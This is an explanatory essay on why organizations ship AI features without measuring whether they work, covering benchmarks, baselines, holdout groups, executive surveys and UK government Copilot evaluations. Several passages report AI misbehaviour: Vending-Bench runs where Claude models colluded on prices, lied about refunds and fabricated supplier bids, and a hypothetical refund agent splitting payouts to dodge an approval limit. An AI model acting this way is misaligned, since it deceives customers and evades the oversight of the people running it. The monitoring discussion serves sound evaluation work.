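# Why organizations ship AI features without measuring whether they work

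## What it means to know that an AI feature works

An AI feature is a function that runs on an AI model, either in a product or in an organization's own work. Examples include a summary at the top of an inbox, a tool that drafts a nurse's notes, and an assistant that answers customers. Organizations of every kind have added such features, many without finding out whether they improve anything or how often they go wrong. This matters for the organizations' finances. It also matters for AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, because some lawmakers and researchers rely on the organizations that use AI to notice when it fails.

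An online retailer might put an assistant on its website to handle refund requests. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and, if the policy allows a refund, sends an instruction to the payment system. Software like this, which takes actions as well as writing text, is called an AI agent. The company that develops and supplies the underlying model is the provider. The retailer is the deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or products, whether or not it built the system. The EU AI Act defines a deployer similarly, as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" outside private life.

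### Four questions about one assistant

Saying the assistant "works" can mean four things: the model scores well on tests; the product, as the retailer has set it up, does the task; the retailer's result improves; or the system doesn't cause harm.

Test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading them. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents. Its retail half gives the agent an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a set of policy rules, and a second language model that plays the customer. After the conversation, the grader compares the shop's database with the correct final state. Scores depend heavily on what the grader checks. *CXBench* (2026) ran seven models through 120 customer-service tasks in six sectors and graded both the end result and whether the model followed the required procedure. A refund assistant that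 paid the right sum without checking the customer's identity, for example, would pass on result but fail on procedure. In banking, 94 percent of runs reached the right result, but only 6 percent did so while also following the procedure. In telecommunications, the figures were 67 and 26 percent.

Suppose the model behind the retailer's assistant does well on both. The product still differs from anything in the benchmark because it includes the retailer's own policy documents, order database, payment tool and limits on what the assistant may pay out without approval. If someone left the extended Christmas returns period out of the policy document, even a model with an excellent score will refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them. Only a product evaluation, which tests the whole deployed system with its data, tools and permissions, would reveal the problem. Many adopters have no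 evaluation staff and use whatever tools are available. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) points out that these tools rarely fit the questions adopters care about.

Even a test of the whole product can check the wrong evidence. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, separates five pieces of evidence: what the model states, the request it sends to a tool, the tool's reply, the resulting change in the records, and the judgment of whether that change was authorized. The assistant can tell a customer that the refund is on its way when no money has moved, so a tester has to check the ledger to see whether the payment happened. Someone also has to compare the payment with the customer's identity, the request and the policy, because the ledger doesn't show whether the retailer owed it.

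Even if the product does its task and the right customers get the right refunds, the retailer may be no better off. Perhaps its staff already got nearly every case right, and customers now call afterwards to make sure the machine understood them. Or the hours that the assistant frees may go into checking its work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term proxy displacement for inferring real-world value from a convenient score without evidence that the score measures it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, similarly points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

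Finally, a better result does not rule out harm and may even come from it. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages vending machines for a year, starting with $500. In a run that the business magazine Inc. described in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By Andon's account, Opus 4.6 also colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds; in one case it offered a customer $3.50 back and then reconsidered. Claude Opus 5 later set a record mean balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which cautions that a simulation does not prove how the model would act in a live business. Still, an owner who watched only the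 balance would have thought both models were successful.

### Measuring a result

The easiest numbers to collect are usage metrics, such as how many customers opened the chat, how many conversations the assistant handled, and how many tokens it consumed. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes and that providers bill for, so the count tends to come with the invoice. The retailer can't tell from any of these metrics whether the refunds were right, and the token count goes up when a customer has to explain the same problem six times.

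An outcome metric measures the result that the retailer wanted to change, such as the share of refund decisions that are correct under its policy, or the number of days between request and payment. If 4 percent of the assistant's decisions are wrong, the retailer needs a baseline to judge whether that is good. The baseline is the value of the same metric from before the launch.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, written for public bodies, advises evaluators to plan the baseline early, partly because AI tools go live so quickly. Once the assistant has replaced the old process, nobody can observe that process any more. The guidance tells evaluators to ask what they can collect retrospectively, and a retailer that kept its correspondence could check a sample of last year's decisions. But old records contain only what somebody wrote down at the time.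 If staff handled refunds by phone and logged only the amounts, the retailer can't work out what share of their decisions was correct.

A before-and-after comparison requires a baseline, but even with one it is a poor test. The retailer needs to know the counterfactual, which is how refunds would have gone over the same months without the assistant. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates before-and-after designs as "a weak estimate of the counterfactual", because other things may have changed the figure. In an invented example, staff got 6 percent of refund decisions wrong in the autumn, the assistant took over in December, and the error rate was 4 percent by February. The drop could be due to a simpler returns policy that the retailer introduced in January. Had the retailer left a random tenth of its customers with human staff, it might have found that the staff's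 error rate in February was 3 percent, in which case the assistant made the error rate a point higher than it would have been.

That tenth is a holdout group, the users or cases that the organization deliberately leaves without the tool so that it can compare results. Holdouts are fairly easy to arrange with digital tools because the organization controls who gets access. The guidance on AI interventions suggests randomizing who gets the tool, or when, so that late starters serve as a comparison for early ones. The natural time to do this is during a pilot, a limited trial before the organization decides on wider use. A retailer that forgot to record a baseline can still use a holdout after launch, if it is willing to take the assistant away from some customers and still has staff who can do the work.

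A company that says it has "seen no benefit" from an AI tool may have compared results and found no difference, or it may never have compared them. The statement is evidence about the tool only if the company made the comparison. Otherwise it reflects the company's failure to measure, and the tool may be helping, doing nothing or doing damage. Claims of success are ambiguous in the same way, because they may rest on a measured gain or only on a rising usage metric.

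### Unreliability and misbehaviour

Unreliability means ordinary errors that recur at some rate in normal use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misread requests as typical errors in customer service. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent can handle a request correctly once and get the identical request wrong the next time. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for running each test repeatedly.

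*τ-bench* introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. Pass^k can differ even when the average success rate is the same. Suppose the assistant succeeds 90 percent of the time. If every kind of request fails one time in ten, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. If one kind of request in ten always fails and the others never do, pass^8 is 90 percent, and the retailer can send that kind to its staff.

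Misbehaviour is action by an AI system outside its instructions or permissions. An assistant that splits a large refund into several small ones to stay below the amount that requires a manager's approval has misbehaved, while one that misreads a date and refunds an item a week too late has made an error. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any unintended or undesirable act, from scamming customers to power-seeking. Errors and misbehaviour can be hard to tell apart from outside. When the assistant announces a refund that never went out, the payment tool may have timed out or the model may be keeping the money to raise the balance, and the customer sees the same message in both cases.

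The distinction between error and misbehaviour matters because checks that catch one can miss the other. Suppose a reviewer examines 200 random refund cases. If 2 percent of all cases contain an error, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 98 percent. If the assistant evades the approval limit in one case out of 10,000, the chance of including such a case is about 2 percent, and even then the reviewer may notice nothing odd in the transcript. A holdout comparison would do no better, because so few cases would not noticeably change an average. An organization can therefore measure its results carefully and know its error rate without knowing whether the assistant misbehaves.

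Not all rule-breaking is rare, though. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-records software, includes 165 tasks with at least one explicit check that the agent did not do something forbidden. Depending on the model, agents failed at least one of these checks on 5 to 15 percent of those tasks. Breaches at that rate would turn up in a modest sample if the reviewer looked at what the agent did as well as what it wrote. However, rates from tests do not carry over to live use. As Palia and colleagues stress, a test designed to find failures can show that a failure is possible, which may be reason enough to fix it, but not how often customers will encounter it.

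### Who could catch a fault

Once the assistant is live, several parties could notice that something is wrong, and each sees a different part of it.

The provider knows the model best, which is why the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, credits developers with "privileged knowledge" in *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*. But the provider does not have the retailer's ledger or returns policy. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite the finding that developers do not know how their models are being used unless a deployer tells them.

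The customer knows whether the money arrived, but often doesn't know what the policy entitled them to, and a customer who received too much has little reason to report it. Participants in NIST's workshops expected most people to ignore automated feedback forms unless they were unhappy. A regulator can compel changes only after it learns of a problem, which is why Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argues for reporting systems. Researchers, auditors and journalists can test the assistant by posing as customers, but the workshop participants noted that third-party evaluations are often one-off events. Who should monitor a system's actions and results after release was still an open question at those workshops.

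That leaves the deployer, which holds the policy, the ledger, the transcripts and the complaints, and can switch the assistant off. Many people hope that deployers will stop a system when it fails, because they see it in its real setting and bear the consequences. Recital 93 of the EU AI Act makes the first point for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It describes deployers as "best placed" to understand how a system is actually used, and therefore able to identify risks that nobody foresaw during development. Recital 91 cites the need to monitor performance in a real-life setting as a reason for giving deployers duties.

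Relying on deployers to catch failures that appear only in use has a clear appeal for safety, because providers' tests then need not catch everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a forum essay, points to failures that arise only once a model runs in an application with real permissions. For example, a model can evade a refund limit only if it has access to a payment system.

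The part about costs rests partly on law. Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even when another company supplied the agent. In a worked example on refunds, it tells businesses to check regularly that the agent handles them correctly and to fix faults quickly. It also warns of fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the economic reasoning behind such rules. A company that must pay for the harm it causes will continue an activity only if the activity is worth more than the harm. Narayanan, in an interview quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, takes the broader view that AI safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs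 no extraordinary steps such as a pause.

The refund assistant also shows two weaknesses in this reasoning. When it pays out too much, the retailer loses money and has good reason to find out. When it wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer keeps money it owes the customer, at least until someone complains or a regulator steps in, so it has a financial incentive to correct the first error and tolerate the second. The retailer may also miss faults it is well placed to see, because someone there needs the records, time and authority to look. Andon Labs, which runs both real and simulated vending machines, reported in August 2025 that its network was still small enough for its staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. A retailer with thousands of refund conversations a day has the same access to its own system, but its staff will never read most of them.

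## How many organizations measure results, and what the surveys can show

Most evidence on how many organizations that deploy AI measure the results comes from surveys of executives, but the questions are often about something else, such as whether AI has raised profits. An executive can answer yes or no even if the company never compared its results with anything. Only "don't know" suggests fairly clearly that the company didn't measure its results, and published charts sometimes leave that answer out.

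Some surveys ask instead whether the company tracks its returns. The answers show which companies say they measure, but each respondent decides what counts as tracking. A company that counts weekly users could answer yes in good faith, even though that measures usage rather than returns.

### The 95 percent figure

The best-known statistic on the subject is that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code, despite $30–40 billion of corporate investment. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a July report from NANDA, a project with roots in the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents to work with one another.

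The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organizations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. The research ran from January to June 2025. The report's opening notes call the findings preliminary, and MIT later described it as unpublished work that had not been peer-reviewed.

The figure seems to come from a chart about task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, unlike general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sixty percent of organizations had looked into such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had successfully implemented one. So out of every 100 organizations, 95 had not successfully implemented a tool, but 40 of those had never looked into one and another 40 had looked into one without running a pilot. Only 15 had run a pilot without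 successfully implementing the tool.

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts five successes for every 20 organizations that ran a pilot, a success rate of one in four. Challapally and colleagues also divide successes by the number of organizations that ran a pilot when they assess general chatbots, and get about 83 percent. For task-specific tools, they instead report a "95% failure rate."

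The 5 percent and 25 percent figures are both very imprecise. The chart gives no sample size, but if it rests on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin infers, 5 percent is two or three organizations. For three successes in 52, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 percent. For three successes among the ten or so organizations that ran pilots, it runs from about 11 to 60 percent. Even these ranges assume a random sample. Challapally and colleagues spoke to people who were willing to discuss AI, and they warn that those people's organizations may differ from the ones that declined.

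The definition of success also shifts. In a note to the chart, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix on methods, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and the return is measured six months after the pilot. The first definition depends on someone's impression, so a company could pass because its chief executive was impressed, but a small saving found by careful measurement would not be enough. Under the appendix's definition, a useful tool fails if nobody chose an indicator for it.

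That makes the 15 failed pilots hard to interpret. Some companies may have measured the result and found nothing. Others may have still been rolling the tool out, or using it daily without having measured its effect. The questionnaire for executives would not have separated these cases, because they answered whether they had "observed measurable ROI" (return on investment) from any deployment, and a company that hadn't measured would have to say no. The report quotes one executive in this position, a vice president of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company, who asked how to quantify the impact of a tool that helps a team work faster but doesn't change revenue or any cost the company can measure.

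Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, objected along similar lines. He pointed out that a tool can miss the report's standard of success and still bring some return, so "unsuccessful" does not mean "zero returns". He called on the project to release its full data or retract the report. Raynovich (2025) quotes him at length in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* and reports finding no data in the report to support the 95 percent figure.

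Six months is also a short time to judge success. Challapally and colleagues report that companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so many of them would still have been rolling the tool out when the six months ended. They acknowledge in the appendix that the window may understate success. A pilot with six months of follow-up by June 2025 must also have ended by December 2024, so the figure, whatever it measures, applies to the AI models of 2024.

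Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with either success rate. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and internally built ones about 33 percent. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33 percent, which is higher than both 5 and 25 percent. Perhaps reaching deployment is a less demanding standard than success. But a table just below presents almost the same two numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different quantity.

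### How the claim changed in the press

The business magazine Fortune covered the report on August 18, 2025, in Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), under a headline that 95 percent of generative AI pilots were failing. The article gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, two to three times the numbers in the report itself. A day later, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) stayed closer to the original, describing organizations with no business return. Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), published in Fortune on August 21, repeated the larger sample. Both Fortune articles also said that internal builds succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased tools, although success rates of 33 and 67 percent mean about half as often.

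By then the 5 percent had acquired several meanings, some of them in the report itself:

| Source | 5 percent of what | What the 5 percent had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, opening sentence | Organizations | Any return at all |
| Challapally and colleagues, next lines | Pilots of integrated AI tools | "Millions in value" |
| Challapally and colleagues, chart | Organizations | A marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit |
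| Estrada | Pilot programs | Rapid revenue growth |
| Kahn | Pilot projects | Any discernible saving or rise in profit |

A company whose pilot saved it $50,000 a year would count among the 5 percent in the first and last rows but among the 95 percent in the second.

Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies linked to AI fell that week. Kahn names the report as one supposed reason, along with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI startups. Kahn thought investors had misread the report, since Challapally and colleagues mostly blamed how companies used the tools, not the models. He also argued that the 95 percent was nothing new, because the consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global had found in 2025 that companies abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. But those two earlier figures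 don't show whether the tools helped. A company can abandon a pilot because the budget ran out, and it can put a tool into production without checking its effect.

NANDA had an interest in the outcome. The report attributes the failures to tools that don't learn or remember, recommends AI agents as the remedy, and lists NANDA among the frameworks that will support them. Wiblin points out that all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Kahn raised the same concern in 2025 but saw no sign that the project had skewed its results.

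The critics' own numbers also need careful reading. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, sells access to a database of more than 130 case studies in which companies reported gains from AI. He argues that 95 percent of companies can't be failing if some of the world's largest are succeeding. But he admits that he has a collection of successes, which can't show how common success is. Wiblin overstates the result when he says the proper headline is that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". Under the chart's definition, a remark about productivity counts as well as profit, and the quarter is probably only two or three companies.

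The report does show that by mid-2025, few organizations in a small, self-selected group had anyone who described a large effect from a task-specific tool. This is weak evidence that the tools failed and no better evidence that companies don't measure results, since the report doesn't count how many did.

### What executives told McKinsey

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey ran a much larger survey, of 1,719 people in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 percent attributed to AI at least some of their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit). That share had hardly moved in a year, although the proportion of AI-using organizations that were scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38 to 44 percent. Meanwhile, 80 percent of respondents said that AI had improved their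 own productivity.

Tinkoff and colleagues interpret the gap between 37 and 80 percent as a failure to turn individual gains into company profits. That may be right, but the two questions also require different kinds of knowledge. People have direct experience of their own work, even if they often misjudge how much a tool speeds it up. To say how much of last year's operating profit came from AI, they have to estimate what the profit would have been without it. A middle manager who finds the company's chatbot useful may not know that, and the finance department may not know either.

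Some of the 63 percent who did not attribute any operating profit to AI may work at companies that measured carefully and found no gain, while others may work at companies that never tried to measure. Reporting no effect on operating profit also doesn't mean that AI produced no return, because Tinkoff and colleagues report that some respondents who saw no effect on the whole company's profit did see financial benefits in particular departments.

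McKinsey's questions about individual departments come closer to separating these cases, but the published results combine them. About 41 percent of respondents whose organizations use AI in supply chain management said that it had cut costs there over the past year. In knowledge management the figure was about 25 percent. The chart leaves out everyone who answered "cost increase", "no change", "not applicable" or "don't know". For supply chains, these four groups make up 59 percent of respondents, but the chart doesn't give the size of each. Separate figures for "no change" and "don't know" would show how much of the apparent lack of savings reflects a lack of measurement.

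McKinsey also asked whether organizations had defined processes for quantifying the impact of their AI projects. "AI high performers" were twice as likely to say that theirs did as other respondents whose organizations used AI. High performers were the roughly 6 percent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of EBIT and described its value as significant.

The ratio alone doesn't show how common such processes are, because 80 percent against 40 and 10 percent against 5 would both be "twice as likely". But it does set an upper limit, since even if every high performer had them, no more than about half of the others could. The scale on McKinsey's chart of these practices ends at 80 percent, which would lower that limit to about 40 percent. The others were 1,429 of the 1,521 respondents in the comparison. So unless McKinsey's "twice" is very approximate, at least half of the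 people answering for organizations that use AI, and probably more, did not report a defined way to quantify what it does.

An earlier McKinsey survey, published in March 2025, found that fewer than one in five organizations tracked well-defined performance indicators for their generative AI tools. The later survey's higher figure doesn't show that measurement has spread, because a "defined process" may involve much less than tracking an indicator for each tool. Neither practice requires a baseline or a holdout group.

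Of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 72 percent were executives or senior managers. They may know better than junior staff whether the company has a process for measuring AI, but they may also have approved the spending. McKinsey also has a stake in the subject, as two of the report's lead authors run its AI consulting business, which helps companies with the practices the report recommends.

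### Companies that don't know their returns

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, asked about unknown returns more directly. Between January and April 2026, it surveyed 1,303 people at organizations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Respondents at the companies it calls low performers did not know the rate of return on 29 percent of their AI initiatives. Roughly 11 percent of organizations did not know how much the respondent's function, such as finance or IT, had spent on AI in 2025, so they could not have calculated a return on that spending even if they had known its exact benefits.

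The 29 percent is a share of low performers' initiatives, not a share of companies. Even low performers had some answer for about 71 percent of their initiatives, though an answer may be anything from a controlled comparison to a guess. The figure is still the clearest evidence of missing measurement in any of these surveys, because "we don't know" can't be mistaken for "we looked and found nothing".

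Despite this uncertainty, 85 percent of the leaders Gartner surveyed planned to spend more on AI in 2026. They had spent an average of 12 percent of their budgets on it in 2025.

Two technology companies have published lower estimates of how many organizations measure results. Version 1, an IT services company that helps clients adopt AI, put the share that consistently tracks outcomes at 16 percent. Komprise, which sells software for managing files and other unstructured data, found that 28 percent had measured their returns. Both companies stand to gain if executives worry that their AI projects are poorly managed. So does Gartner, which announced its results along with advice for its clients and a list of its upcoming conferences. A commercial interest can influence which questions a company asks and which answers it headlines, even if the numbers are accurate.

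In surveys by the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a consultancy, by contrast, many firms say they track the returns on generative AI. The wording of the questions could explain much of the disagreement. If a company calculated the return on one project last year, its finance chief could truthfully say in one survey that it measures returns and in another that it does not consistently track outcomes.

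Organizations that don't sell consulting tend to ask about use, not results. The US Census Bureau, for example, surveys businesses on whether they use AI. Payment records are harder to distort than executives' opinions, but they don't measure results either. They can show that a retailer paid for a refund assistant, but not whether the refunds were right. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which 55.9 percent of the US businesses in its sample paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. He treats use, payment and financial return as separate questions.

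### Does measuring make AI projects succeed?

McKinsey and Gartner both associate measurement with success and recommend it. In Gartner's survey, high performers reported positive returns on 81 percent of their AI initiatives, but Gartner defines high performers partly as companies that constantly track returns and discontinue projects that do badly. This definition partly accounts for the 81 percent, because closing failed projects raises the success rate of those that remain. Suppose two companies each start ten projects, and five at each company make money. If one company closes four of its five unprofitable projects, five of its remaining six are profitable, or 83 percent, while the other company stays at 50 percent. The first company saved money by closing those projects, but it was no better at making AI work.

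A company needs some way of attributing profit to AI before it can say that AI produced 5 percent of its EBIT, as McKinsey's high performers do. Companies that don't measure this will tend to be left out of the high-performing group even if their AI is just as profitable.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 200 companies, 80 measure the impact of AI. AI produces at least 5 percent of profits at 40 of the 200. Measuring doesn't change the odds of success, so 16 of those 40 companies measure and 24 don't. In the survey, all 16 report their success. Of the 24 that don't measure, six guess correctly and the rest say they don't know. The survey therefore finds 22 high performers, of which 16, or 73 percent, measure impact. Of the remaining 178 companies, 64, or 36 percent, measure it. High performers appear twice as likely to measure, which is McKinsey's ratio, although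 measuring had no effect on results.

Success can also lead to measurement, because a project that seems to be going well attracts a bigger budget, and the finance team then wants to know what the money is buying. Or good management may produce both the success and the measurement. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The high performers were also twice as likely to say that senior leaders were committed to AI projects, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI. With only 92 high performers in the sample, isolating the contribution of any one of these habits would be hard.

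Measuring may still help. A retailer that discovers its refund assistant makes more mistakes than its staff did can fix or withdraw it, while one that never checks would discover the problem only by chance. A researcher could test whether measuring helps in practice by helping a random half of a group of companies measure their results, then comparing how the two halves fared. A survey that records who measures and who succeeds at the same moment can't show whether measuring led to the success.

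### What the surveys agree on

Direct estimates of how many organizations measure results range from 16 percent to what Wharton and GBK describe as "many." These estimates can't be averaged because the surveys asked different questions of different kinds of respondents. None of them establishes what share of AI projects fail. The financial questions also leave out much of what matters for safety. For example, a retailer could know exactly how much money its refund assistant saves without knowing how many customers the assistant wrongly turned away.

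Together, the surveys do support the narrower claim that, as of 2026, many organizations using AI were paying for at least some AI projects without knowing whether they brought a return. Some of these organizations had revenues in the tens of millions of dollars or more.

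## Why the effect of an AI tool is hard to measure

Some organizations never try to find out what their AI tools achieve, but even those that try don't always succeed. In autumn 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Three government evaluations of Copilot, covering nearly the same months, give different figures for the time it saved, and none establishes whether the departments got more done.

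### A pilot with 1,000 licences

The evaluation with the most detail on individual tasks is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department had 1,000 licences for October to December 2024. Volunteers took about 70 percent of them, and the rest went to a random sample of staff across directorates and grades. In November the department asked licence holders to keep a week-long diary of every task they used Copilot for. Its analysts later interviewed 13 users, consulted six colleagues without licences, and watched 11 people carry out set tasks.

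The analysts collected no data from participants before the pilot began, so they had no baseline. Of the people who returned diaries, 60 percent said Copilot had made them more satisfied with their jobs, but the department couldn't compare this with their satisfaction in September. The department also warned that something other than Copilot might have affected the answers.

The volunteers created another problem, because people who put themselves forward for an AI tool are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. They were also more likely to return their diaries. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate it puts at 32 percent, and 82 percent of them came from volunteers. That works out to roughly 35 percent of the volunteers and 18 percent of the randomly chosen staff. The department did not reweight the results because the two groups were about equally satisfied with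 Copilot. But only about 54 diaries came from randomly chosen staff, too few to reveal a modest difference, and the department lists no similar comparison of the two groups' time savings.

Of the 300 respondents, about 215 (72 percent) were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, and fewer than 1 percent were dissatisfied. Most of the others skipped the question. But the department doesn't know what the roughly 700 licence holders without a usable diary thought. Some of them may have had little to report, since only about 30 percent of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day.

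### Correcting the time savings

The claimed saving is the difference between how long respondents recorded each diary task taking with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department saw two ways this overstates the benefit. Sometimes people threw Copilot's output away, so they had wasted the time spent getting it. And sometimes they did a task only because they had Copilot, so they would not otherwise have spent any time on it.

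The department therefore asked respondents whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. If either answer was no, the department replaced the claimed saving with a loss equal to the time the task took with Copilot.

Suppose someone records four tasks, with claimed savings of 8, 20, 10 and 5 minutes, or 43 minutes in total. But they spent 15 minutes on the third task and then discarded the output, and they spent 10 minutes on the fourth, which they would never have done by hand. The corrected total is 8 + 20 − 15 − 10, or 3 minutes.

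In the real diaries, the correction made little difference to some tasks and transformed others:

| Task | Mean saving claimed (hours) | After removing unused outputs | After also removing unnecessary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
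| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the mean time saved on each type of task by the number of times people recorded that type gives a rough total. For the 15 types with both figures, the claimed savings are about 1,400 hours and the corrected savings about 600. An organization that used the same diaries without the two extra questions would have reported more than twice the corrected savings.

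The corrected figure still relies on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken by hand. In the example, if the person overestimated the manual time for the second task by 5 minutes, the net saving of 3 minutes becomes a loss of 2.

### When faster work is worse

To check the diaries, the department gave short office tasks to people with and without Copilot and timed them. An analyst marked the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which results were produced with Copilot.

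| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Timing the work on the slide would have shown a saving of more than seven minutes, but not that the work was much less accurate. If a colleague then has to correct the slide, the correction may take more of their time than the tool saved its user.

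Each figure is an average over two or three people, so one skilled Excel user could have reversed the last row. The Department for Business and Trade acknowledges this, but it also concludes that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries, which suggests that bias in the diaries was small. The match was poor for two of the four tasks. The diaries recorded a time saving on data analysis, where the observed Copilot users were slower, and no net time saving on presentations, where they were faster.

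The diaries don't provide the missing measure of quality. The department asked respondents whether they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, and 22 percent said yes, while 43 percent said no. The 22 percent are people who noticed an error at some point in the pilot, so the figure doesn't show how many of Copilot's outputs contained one.

### Twenty-six minutes and nineteen minutes

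The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) puts the average time saved in a cross-government trial at 26 minutes a day per user, or 13 working days a year. The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They chose from ranges running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. They had no comparison group and did not correct for discarded or unnecessary work.

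The corrected diaries from the Department for Business and Trade give a similar result, about 25 minutes per respondent per working day. The uncorrected diaries give about 55 minutes. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the department cautions against comparing its findings with those of other departments because their methods differed.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026) improved on both by adding a comparison group. The department asked 1,716 people with licences and 2,535 without how much time they spent on eight routine tasks, then compared the two groups, so nobody had to imagine what work would have been like without Copilot. The evaluation reports a saving of 19 minutes a day.

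The 19 minutes is apparently the saving on a typical task, not the total for a day. The department defines its measure as an average across the eight tasks, and the savings on the individual tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, do average 19. They add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe, because when the department asked users directly how much time Copilot saved them, only 30 percent said more than an hour.

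The department also distributed licences first come, first served, often with a manager's encouragement, and the comparison group couldn't correct for this. People with licences were much more interested in AI than the comparison group. The analysts estimated a saving of 10 to 12 minutes before adjusting for that interest, and 19 minutes after. They suggest that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's effect.

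This may be right, and the analysts had chosen their final model before they saw the data. But they had no baseline measure of interest, so in February and March 2025 they asked people how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot. Someone who had enjoyed using it for months may have remembered being more interested than they were. If so, the adjustment distorts the estimate, as the department partly concedes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 19 minutes is narrow, from 17 to 22, but it accounts only for sampling error, and the choice to adjust for interest moved the estimate by much more.

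### Developers who thought they were faster

A randomized trial avoids the problem with volunteers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with sixteen experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers had believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

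The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025, which are long out of date. The developers' misjudgment of their own work matters more for anyone running a survey today. In a later report on its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) puts the developers' average overestimate at 40 percentage points, even though they were experts judging work they had just done. METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, so nobody knows whether office workers using Copilot would be off by as much.

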